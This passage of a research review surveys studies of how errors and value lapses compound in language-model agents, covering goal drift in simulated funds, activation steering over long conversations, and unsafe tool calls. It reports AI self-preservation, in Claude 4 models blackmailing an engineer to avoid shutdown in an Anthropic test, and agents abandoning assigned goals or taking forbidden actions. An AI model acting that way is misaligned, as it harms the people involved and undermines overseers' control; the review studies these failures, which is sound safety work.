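Simchowitz and colleagues found that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a robot's joint, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where disturbances normally fade away. The demonstrations may not reveal which of two similar systems the learner is controlling, and corrections that stabilize one can destabilize the other. In one simulation, the learned policies eventually did worse than applying no control at all. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the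 problem, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can also reduce it. The result matters more for robots than for text-based agents, because a language model chooses each token from a finite list.

These theorems give limits on what can happen but do not predict what a particular model will do. For a language model, the outcome depends on whether one error makes others more likely.

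### Three patterns behind the same error rate

A model that chooses wrongly in 1% of isolated tests might behave in very different ways over a run of 50 steps. It might have an independent 1% chance of error at every step. It might behave perfectly in 99% of runs and badly throughout the rest, perhaps because it occasionally misunderstands its instructions. Or each error might make further errors more likely. The last row of the table shows this third case, with a 1% chance of error per step until the first error and a 10% chance afterwards.

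| Pattern | Runs with at least one error | Average errors per run | Average errors in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 39% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| A fixed share of bad runs | 1% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Errors that feed on earlier errors | 39% | 1.4 | 3.7 |

If a single error is a disaster, such as publishing a password, independent slips are about 39 times as dangerous as errors confined to a fixed share of runs. If harm builds up slowly, the two patterns are equally harmful on average, but the second concentrates the harm in a few runs. Errors that make further errors more likely are at least as harmful as either pattern in both cases.

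Failures of values probably cluster in certain situations, and in the runs that reach them, more than independent slips would. An arithmetic slip can happen almost anywhere, but a model that wrongly considers a small bribe acceptable will probably make that mistake every time someone offers one. One error may also lead to another if the model treats its past conduct as a guide to what it should do next.

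### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, without letting them reason before answering.

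A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without an error. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models also became less accurate as the task went on. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

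To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn even when the history was correct, so length alone reduced accuracy. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with a correct history but still did worse when it contained errors.

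Qwen3's reasoning versions, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not self-condition, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they may have treated each turn as a new problem. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped, which is consistent with the second reason. Telling models to check their previous answers had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

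This experiment tests competence at addition, so it doesn't show that one selfish act makes a model more likely to commit another. But the suggested mechanism, in which a model continues the pattern in its context, could also apply to conduct. Sinha and colleagues also read labelled examples of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide objectively which steps count as errors in such tasks.

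### Agents under pressure to change goals

Experiments on *goal drift*, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal, bear more directly on values. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The researchers used the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, to tell the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every stock suited one goal or the other.

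In the first experiment, the agent invested over 30 rounds while receiving news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

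When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. When the prompt also told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other, the drift almost disappeared.

This result reflects the agents' priorities more than their competence. They could pursue the goal, since a few extra sentences got them to do it. In the profit condition, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more than the weaker ones. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. However, an agent that received a stream of complaints might reasonably have concluded that its employer wanted something else.

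In the second experiment, the agent began by pursuing profit as a temporary step towards its real goal of reducing emissions, and then had to recognize when to switch to that goal. All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the temporary phase in 240 runs, even though that phase lasted as many as 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell all the profitable but polluting stocks it already held. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

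Arike and colleagues then tested why a long history caused drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of these sentences. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

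Copying an old pattern resembles self-conditioning, although the earlier investments were correct when the agent made them. This copying can defeat a value intervention without changing the model's answers about its values in a fresh conversation. But Arike and colleagues tested goals given in a prompt, not goals instilled by training. Steering complicates this further because software can reapply a vector at every step, while a system prompt stays in one place as the history grows.

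### Drift that newer agents inherit

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiments with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. In the profit condition with a strong prompt, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 rounds, during which it drifted towards low-emission stocks, and gave its whole history to a newer model to continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when starting fresh, generally drifted further in the same direction. The reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

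The same problem appeared when GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 rounds as a temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all the drift within ten rounds of taking over. Most other models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

This is the danger the T²ε argument describes. An agent may behave well in every state it reaches by itself but badly in a state that a mistake has created. The new agent inherited both the portfolio and the conversation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Researchers could do so by giving the new agent the same portfolio with a clean history.

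Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini sometimes kept old stocks until the researchers specified that its budget included the fund's existing holdings. After that, it followed the goal consistently. An evaluator looking only at the portfolio would have mistaken the effect of an unclear budget instruction for a change of values.

Another experiment tested whether a model could abandon its own past behaviour. Each model pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then edited its original system prompt to require low emissions and let it continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, whereas the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models could switch. Mixtures of the two goals were extremely rare, so the failures looked more like whole runs going wrong than independent slips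 within runs. The models that failed to switch may not have detected the edit, since they received no new message about it.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The pressure came from patients' deaths and from messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models resisted, and nearly all recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The task was simpler than investing because the agent only had to sort a queue.

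In the emergency room, an agent that drifted from its instructions would have treated the sickest patients first, as most people would probably want. A low drift score means that an agent kept to its instructions, which may conflict with the values its developer tried to instil.

The agent's values may also affect how far it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that agents are more likely to abandon goals that conflict with their values. Its own tests gave coding agents a constraint that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security, and recorded violations over a series of programming tasks. It identifies several possible causes of drift, including the agent's values, the accumulated context and outside pressure. A fixed error rate per step would not capture the effect of values, because the same agent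 might be reliable about security and unreliable about efficiency.

### Moral dilemmas in five stages

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested values more directly, without assigning the model a goal. They used GPT-4o to write moral dilemmas that become more serious over five stages, and kept 3,302 of them. A dilemma might begin with whether to return a lost wallet when you badly need money. Later, a stranger who seems unfamiliar with the wallet claims it, and then threatens you with a knife.

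At each stage, the model chooses between two actions that represent different values, such as care, fairness, loyalty or liberty. From the second stage on, it also sees the earlier stages and its own choices. Three language models assigned the values to the actions, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed. Wu and colleagues scored each value by how often a tested model chose it when it was available, on a scale from −0.5 (never) to 0.5 (always).

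The nine models mostly kept the same general priorities but changed how strongly they held them. Scores for care stayed between about 0.13 and 0.24. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182, and GPT-4o's aversion to liberty weakened from −0.232 to −0.164. At least one preference changed direction, although Wu and colleagues state that none did. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from slightly favouring sanctity, at 0.02, to avoiding it, at −0.083.

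These changes concern values, since the task requires little skill and neither option is a mistake. But they aren't clear evidence of drift. The fifth dilemma is much more serious than the first, and a person with stable values might also weigh fairness differently when deciding about torture than when deciding about a wallet. Wu and colleagues report that hiding the earlier stages made the models favour care and choose less consistently, so the earlier stages do seem to affect later choices. A better test would give models the same final dilemma after different earlier choices.

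The study also reports that some models, including DeepSeek-V3, have values that don't form a consistent ranking. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time, and care over fairness only 52% of the time. These figures still rank care first, sanctity second and fairness third, so they show that the strength of the preferences varies from pair to pair, but not that the preferences form a cycle.

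The dilemmas are only partly sequential. GPT-4o wrote all five stages in advance, so a model that keeps the wallet faces the same next stage as one that returns it. The experiment can therefore show whether a model's past choices influence its judgment, but not how a bad choice leads to a worse situation.

### Whether newer models correct themselves

Newer models resist pressure better than 2024 models, and reasoning often helps them ignore a bad history. But the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still struggled with an inherited portfolio. Both are 2025 models, and current ones may do better.

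Agents often recover from errors in ordinary tasks, but far from always. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, so partial recovery was apparently no better than none. Some of the gap between full recovery and the other two groups may exist because easier tasks allow both recovery and success.

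The same study suggests that correcting an error can help later in the run. In 613 pairs of errors, agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. A history that includes a correction may have the opposite effect from the uncorrected errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The difference may also arise because some types of error are always easier to fix.

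Small models are much less reliable. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, and had limited success at correcting them without help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for them to find. If so, models could become more reliable overall but worse at correcting their remaining mistakes.

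An agent's need for outside feedback is a particular problem when its mistakes involve values. A failed test or an error message often reveals faulty code, but when an agent treats a customer unfairly, the sale may go through as usual, with nothing in the context to indicate a mistake. Recovery rates from ordinary agent tasks therefore probably overstate how often an agent would notice and correct a lapse in its values.

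## Activation steering moved from one reply to conversations and agents

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's strength based on single replies. If the vector then has less effect in an agent, it may work less well there even at the best strength, or the agent may only need a different strength. A wrong strength is much easier to fix, because the developer only has to change one number.

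### Why one strength is not enough

A *dose-response curve* shows how a vector's effect changes with its strength α. The effect typically starts near zero, rises and then levels off. A simple formula with this shape is:

effect = 100 / (1 + (m / α)^k)

The effect is a percentage of the largest change the vector can produce, m is the strength that produces half that change, and k determines how steeply the effect rises. Suppose a vector that makes a model refuse requests has m = 5 and k = 2 in chat, but m = 6 and k = 6 when the same model runs as an agent.

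| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 8% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 72% | 85% | 1.18 |
| 10 | 80% | 96% | 1.19 |

The full curves show that the agent needs 20% more strength to reach half the effect and then responds more abruptly. Testing only at a strength of 4 would therefore suggest that the vector loses most of its effect in the agent, while testing only at 8 would suggest that it gains some.

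### Refusal in chat and in an agent

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) measured how the effect of steering a model's tendency to refuse requests differs between chat and agent tasks. The first version compared the two effects at one steering strength or a few similar ones. A later revision fitted whole curves of effect against strength and rejected the first version's main interpretation.

For each curve, Pinto used the same 200 requests in both settings. In chat, the model answered the request directly. In the agent setting, the request appeared in a ReAct prompt, a common format where the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. Pinto tried to increase refusals in some tests and reduce them in others. Each curve had to include at least five steering strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest. Pinto also compared the steering vector with random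 vectors of the same size.

The revision covers six models and eight combinations of a model and an aim. Pinto excluded two combinations because their half-effect strengths lay outside the range where the comparison was valid. In all five combinations in the main analysis, the agent effect was larger than the chat effect at some strengths and smaller at others. The ratio of the two effects therefore depends on the strength a tester chooses, and the half-effect strengths give a more stable comparison.

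| Model and aim | Change in half-effect strength from chat to agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |

Llama's half-effect strength rose from 4.84 to 5.85, about 21%. The other models' half-effect strengths fell, although the change for Qwen2.5-3B could be zero. Gemma 3 12B, which Pinto added later, also needed less strength as an agent. A developer who kept the chat strength for the agent would steer Llama too weakly and Qwen2.5-7B too strongly. Strength has a different scale in each model, so the table doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B changed twelve times as much as Llama.

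Pinto also tested whether the agent curves differed from the chat curves mainly in the steering strength needed or in the size of the effect. A difference in the strength needed fitted the data better in all five combinations. When Pinto left out the highest strengths, where the comparison becomes unreliable, it was still clearly the better fit in only three.

These results favour miscalibration over a general weakening. The evidence that any model needs stronger steering as an agent is weak. It comes only from Llama, and the interval for Llama's change includes zero under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include.

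Pinto counted a reply as a refusal only if it was also coherent. This requirement matters for one excluded combination, steering OLMo-2-7B to refuse more. At a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat replies and only two of the agent replies were coherent. Replies became incoherent at different rates in the two settings, which partly explains why the agent seemed to need a higher estimated strength than chat did.

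The first version of the paper reported ratios from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B and treated them as properties of the models. Pinto later went back to the original data and found that, of the 25 combinations of model, aim and layer tested at several strengths in both settings, only one had a wide enough range to fit a curve. The revision also withdraws the claim that the direction of the effect varies between models, because a ratio of 0.43 means the vector had less effect in the agent but still pushed the model the intended way.

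### What changes between chat and the agent

Most agents needed less steering strength. They should have needed more if their long prompts produced larger activations, because a push of fixed size would then matter less. Pinto also checked whether the same setting delivers a different push inside the model in the two contexts. Correcting for this reversed none of the changes, but the check covered only three combinations and two models.

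The prompt's format seems to matter more than the tools. In the first version, Pinto added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the "thought, action, observation" format accounted for almost all the change in the ratio, and running the tool loop added almost nothing. Steering Qwen throughout changed its refusal rate by 47.5 points, and steering it only before the first tool result changed the rate by 42.0 points. Steering only after that result had no effect. When Pinto later repeated the analysis with half-effect strengths on a Gemma model, most of the change again came from the format.

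The experiment therefore tests a new format well but tests sequential choice only weakly. The tools always returned the same values, so the model's actions barely influenced what it saw next. Many runs may also have been short. At the half-effect strength, Pinto could confirm that at least 73% of Llama's runs lasted five turns, but could confirm this for only 4% of runs in one other combination. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, which may explain a small part of the difference.

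Developers can't yet use chat data to calculate how strongly to steer an agent. Pinto published a forecast for a new model before testing it, and the forecast was wrong. For now, developers have to try a range of steering strengths in the agent itself.

Cook and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths, so miscalibration cannot easily explain Gemma 3's resistance to steering in job search unless the useful strengths lay outside that range. Miscalibration could better explain a null result in an agent when a study tests only one strength, chosen in chat.

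### How earlier steering reaches later turns

A steering strength that works for the first reply may be wrong for the tenth, because some effects of steering persist through the conversation. Most obviously, steering changes the words the model writes. Those words become part of its input on the next turn, and it may continue their pattern, much as the models in the addition experiments continued their own errors.

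The other trace is in the keys and values, intermediate numbers that a language model calculates for each token and uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. Software usually caches these numbers to avoid recalculating them. If steering was on when the model processed a token, the stored numbers reflect the push. When the model processes each new token, it draws on these numbers and also receives another push.

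Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Activation Duality*, attribute the breakdown of steered conversations to this accumulation, and propose intervening in attention, the part of the model that reads the stored numbers. If every reply is 300 tokens long, the model has 300 steered tokens in its context when it begins its second reply and 5,700 when it begins its twentieth. Testers who choose the steering strength using only first replies choose it before any steered tokens have accumulated from earlier replies.

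Emptying the cache doesn't necessarily remove contamination from earlier steering. Pinto's software recalculated the whole conversation on every turn, but it steered the old tokens again each time, which produced the same numbers a correct cache would have held. The first version of the paper stated that recalculating ruled out contamination from stored numbers, and the revision acknowledges this equivalence. To isolate the influence of the earlier words, an experimenter would have to process the old text with steering off and steer only the new reply.

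Pinto directly compared stored and recalculated activations, with 7,400 runs of each kind. One set contained 199 requests and the other 200. The rules Pinto had set in advance required the sets to match exactly, so Pinto did not score the main comparison.

### Twenty turns of conversation

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested several steering methods over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They tried to make the model bring up a topic such as islands, drug regulation or mathematics in its answers. They used five topics with six opening prompts each, for 30 conversations per method, and followed every opening with the same series of general questions. They tuned each vector on the first turn and kept the stored activations throughout the conversation.

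Their own method tries to remove irrelevant content from the vector. Suppose the examples for "fishing" happen to include many recipes. An ordinary average difference will then push the model towards both fishing and cooking. The new method works in three steps:

1. Average the activations for every topic, and subtract the mean of all these averages from the average for the target topic.
2. Find the directions in which the target's examples lie far from this overall mean while those of other topics stay close to it.
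3. Keep only the part of the difference that lies along those directions.

The researchers form the matrix A = S_target − r · S_others, where S measures how widely a set of examples spreads in each direction and r sets the penalty for directions shared with other topics. They keep the leading eigenvectors of A as their directions.

To test this, they drew about 90% of the examples from one subject. The average-difference vector lost 46% of its score without the filtering step and 12% with it.

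In the long conversations, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on topic and fluency. A reply counted as good if it scored at least 1 on both. The table compares the averages for the first three and last three turns.

| Method | Good replies | On topic | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% → 10% | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% |
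| New method | 93% → 80% | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% |

The standard vector kept the topic in the conversation about as often as before, but the model began repeating itself. With the system prompt, the replies were fluent but wandered off the topic. A tester who scored only the topic would have missed the repetition and judged the standard vector stable.

This decline could itself be a form of miscalibration, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best on the first turn. Weaker steering might have kept the text readable for longer. The standard vector also produced only 36% good replies at the start, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a well-chosen vector of the same kind would hold up.

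The new method's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, could be due to chance. The difference would have a standard error of about 6 points even if all 90 replies behind each figure were independent, and replies from the same conversation are not. The fluency ratings are also rough. In a separate study of single replies, they correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.19), mainly because people gave most replies the top score. The experiment also steered topics, such as islands, which are simpler to maintain in a conversation than values.

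### Honesty over several turns and in a game

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In their honesty scenarios, the system prompt told the model about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions. The researchers then steered it towards honesty. In a second set of tests, they instructed a model to be dismissive and steered it towards compassion.

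They compared steering every token by the same amount with two conditional methods, which steer only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest or dismissive side of a boundary. One method moves the activation to a fixed target on the other side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so an activation close to the boundary moves only slightly.

The team chose the steering strengths using single replies, then applied them unchanged to longer conversations with Llama 3.3 70B. The honesty test used 20 conversations of five turns, and the compassion test used 40 of ten turns. All three methods restored the intended trait throughout. With constant steering, however, replies became more repetitive, and coherence declined over the ten turns of the compassion test. The conditional methods kept the text coherent, and the reflecting method caused the least repetition.

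As in the 20-turn test, the intended effect lasted while the side effects of constant steering built up. The comparisons are also better than in most steering studies, because Herbster and colleagues scored the trait and the text's coherence separately and included unsteered models with honest instructions and with malicious ones.

They then used the honesty vector in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors have to deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with the reflecting method. The researchers had not built the vector from this game, and the pressure to lie came from the game, not an instruction to deceive.

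However, an impostor can lose because it is honest or because it plays badly, and the win rate doesn't show which. This is a particular concern for the 95% result, because the fixed-target method also lowered Llama's scores on general ability tests when it steered for honesty. The reflecting method largely preserved those abilities, so its 80% result is more convincing.

Honesty may carry over more easily than patience because it requires much the same behavior in every state. An honest player tells the truth about what happened throughout the game, whereas whether a patient job searcher accepts depends on the offer.

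### Risk preferences and traits in agents

Another experiment suggests that the way researchers build a risk vector makes a large difference. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. They estimated from these choices how strongly the model preferred each gamble, used regression to predict that preference from the model's activations, and took the regression coefficients as the steering vector.

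The vector shifted the model's choices in four new gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. It also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 real activities, including bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. A vector built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the gambles. The Federal Reserve team also built its vectors by contrast, though it used whole prompts. A vector based on the models' own choices might therefore have worked better in job search.

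But this is transfer between kinds of question, and no answer affected a later one. Zhu and colleagues also changed the intervention between tasks, steering layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the risk ratings. They picked the best layer for each task using the same questions on which they reported the results. A real agent might have to judge a risk and act on it in a single reply, so a developer would have to choose one layer or steer several. The study includes samples of steered text but no measure of coherence.

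Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested steering in agents that could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, and each run lasted up to five turns. The 1,800 runs consisted of 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, so every comparison is between only 50 steered runs and the same 50 unsteered runs.

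At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector cut the average number of requests for help from 1.04 per run to 0.12 and raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls is about one standard deviation (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43). The effect was about the same at a strength of 3, but above 5 the agent stopped using tools altogether.

The vector for eagerness to use tools had opposite effects at different strengths. At a strength of 2, the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, it fell to 26%, and the model made 4.26 calls per run, mostly web searches. A developer who tested only a strength of 2 would have concluded that the vector made the model less eager to use tools.

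Yap measured coherence only indirectly, by counting runs without any tool calls. This measure is crude because a model can give a sensible answer without a tool or make many pointless calls. The study shows that steering can work in an agent, but it has no matching chat test to show whether the effect was larger or smaller than in chat.

The timing of the steering mattered too. Autonomy steering had no effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, but it worked when applied only while the model read its prompt. In the first version of Pinto's paper, by contrast, copying the steered activations from the prompt into an unsteered run of Qwen2.5-7B changed refusal by only 2.5 points, compared with 50 points for continuous steering. The two models have different architectures and the behaviours differ, so stored activations may carry an effect forward in some systems and hardly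 at all in others.

All five of Yap's vectors mainly affected how readily the model acted by itself instead of asking the user. The vectors for persistence and for attitude to risk, the traits closest to those in job search, reduced requests for help but didn't lead the agent to do significantly more by itself. The risk vector failed even though it came from a probe that predicted its trait as accurately as the probe for tool use did. A different steering strength probably wouldn't have helped with persistence or risk, because Yap tried several and the higher ones only suppressed the agent's activity further.

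## Values trained in chat and tested on agents with tools

Fine-tuning has no steering strength to set, but its results depend on the training examples. Developers have done most safety training on conversations, where the worst a model can do is write something harmful. An agent with tools can also send emails, change records or transfer money, and a model that has learned to decline harmful requests in conversation may not have learned to refrain from harmful actions.

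### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, in matched versions. One version was an ordinary chat message. Another made the same request but gave the model tools from finance, healthcare, education or law, such as one that places a trade or changes a grade. A program checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or entering a false approval.

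The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call, depending on whether it had refused the chat version. The last column is calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
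| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe tool calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal predicts safer action, though only very weakly for Qwen. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

The presence of tools may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also reworded the requests to name specific tools. Adding safety rules to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

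Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations. They found a direction associated with refusal in each model, and in four of the five models the activations along it were weaker when tools were present. Restoring them to their chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, so a weaker refusal signal explains part of the failure. The restoration worked mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Steering along the same direction removed nearly all unsafe calls only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the text.

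Stronger models have a related problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on harmful requests in six regulated fields. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorized. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, because in most of the six fields any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, even if the model then declines to share the records it looked up.

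These failures can become less common as a session continues. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven models complete up to 20 ordinary tool tasks before receiving a harmful request. Every model was least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6% of requests at the start of a session and 58% after 20 tasks, while the largest Gemma 4 model they tested rose from 83% to 92%.

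The models' own good conduct doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Sun and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with stock phrases such as "Sure, I can help", safety still improved, and in some models it improved more. They suggest that a history of ordinary tasks gradually activates a cautious "agent persona". A harmful request may also stand out more after a series of harmless ones. Both explanations are compatible with the finding that models continue their own mistakes, because these histories contained ordinary tasks and no planted errors.

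### What Claude 4 did when its training ran out

The most detailed account of such a failure in a commercial model comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it published tests that put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent handling a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and finds evidence that the person responsible is having an affair. Models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed that person.

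In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on habits from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

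They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. They think that in the blackmail test the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would, with an AI that fights for its survival.

They offer several pieces of evidence for this account:

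- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had become attached to the Claude character, although the rate was still quite high under its own name.
- Training the underlying model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories didn't target blackmail or the other tests.
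- Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness continued to reduce misbehaviour. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen.

The fiction experiment tests the explanation most directly, because it changes the habit thought to cause the problem. But good examples might improve behaviour whatever the original cause, so the result fits the explanation without proving it.

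A gap in training data can cause a failure at the first decision, without any earlier mistakes. The blackmail test differs from the runs in which errors compound because Anthropic planted the incriminating emails, so the model didn't reach them through an error of its own.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

If the problem is a gap in the data, the obvious remedy is to add examples of the right behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tried this using three tests that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, and trained the model on replies that resisted the temptation. They then measured how often it misbehaved on the tests.

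| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with reasons, in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the right action alone had a small effect, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. To get replies with better reasons, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They kept the replies that resisted temptation and removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to reply this way without being told to.

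Both sets of replies show the same choice, so the difference in results must come from something else in the text. The researchers attribute it to the explicit ethical reasoning. The instructions may also have changed other features of the replies, such as how openly the model raises objections, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

The advice data is further from the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model, which has no tools, only talks about it. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defences to act on a larger part of the network without human approval. The model declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated outage, and suggests immediate action only for measures that are easy to reverse. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas built to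 resemble the tests.

The quality of the advice accounts for most of this effect. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. A model trained on data without this step misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as a model with no added training.

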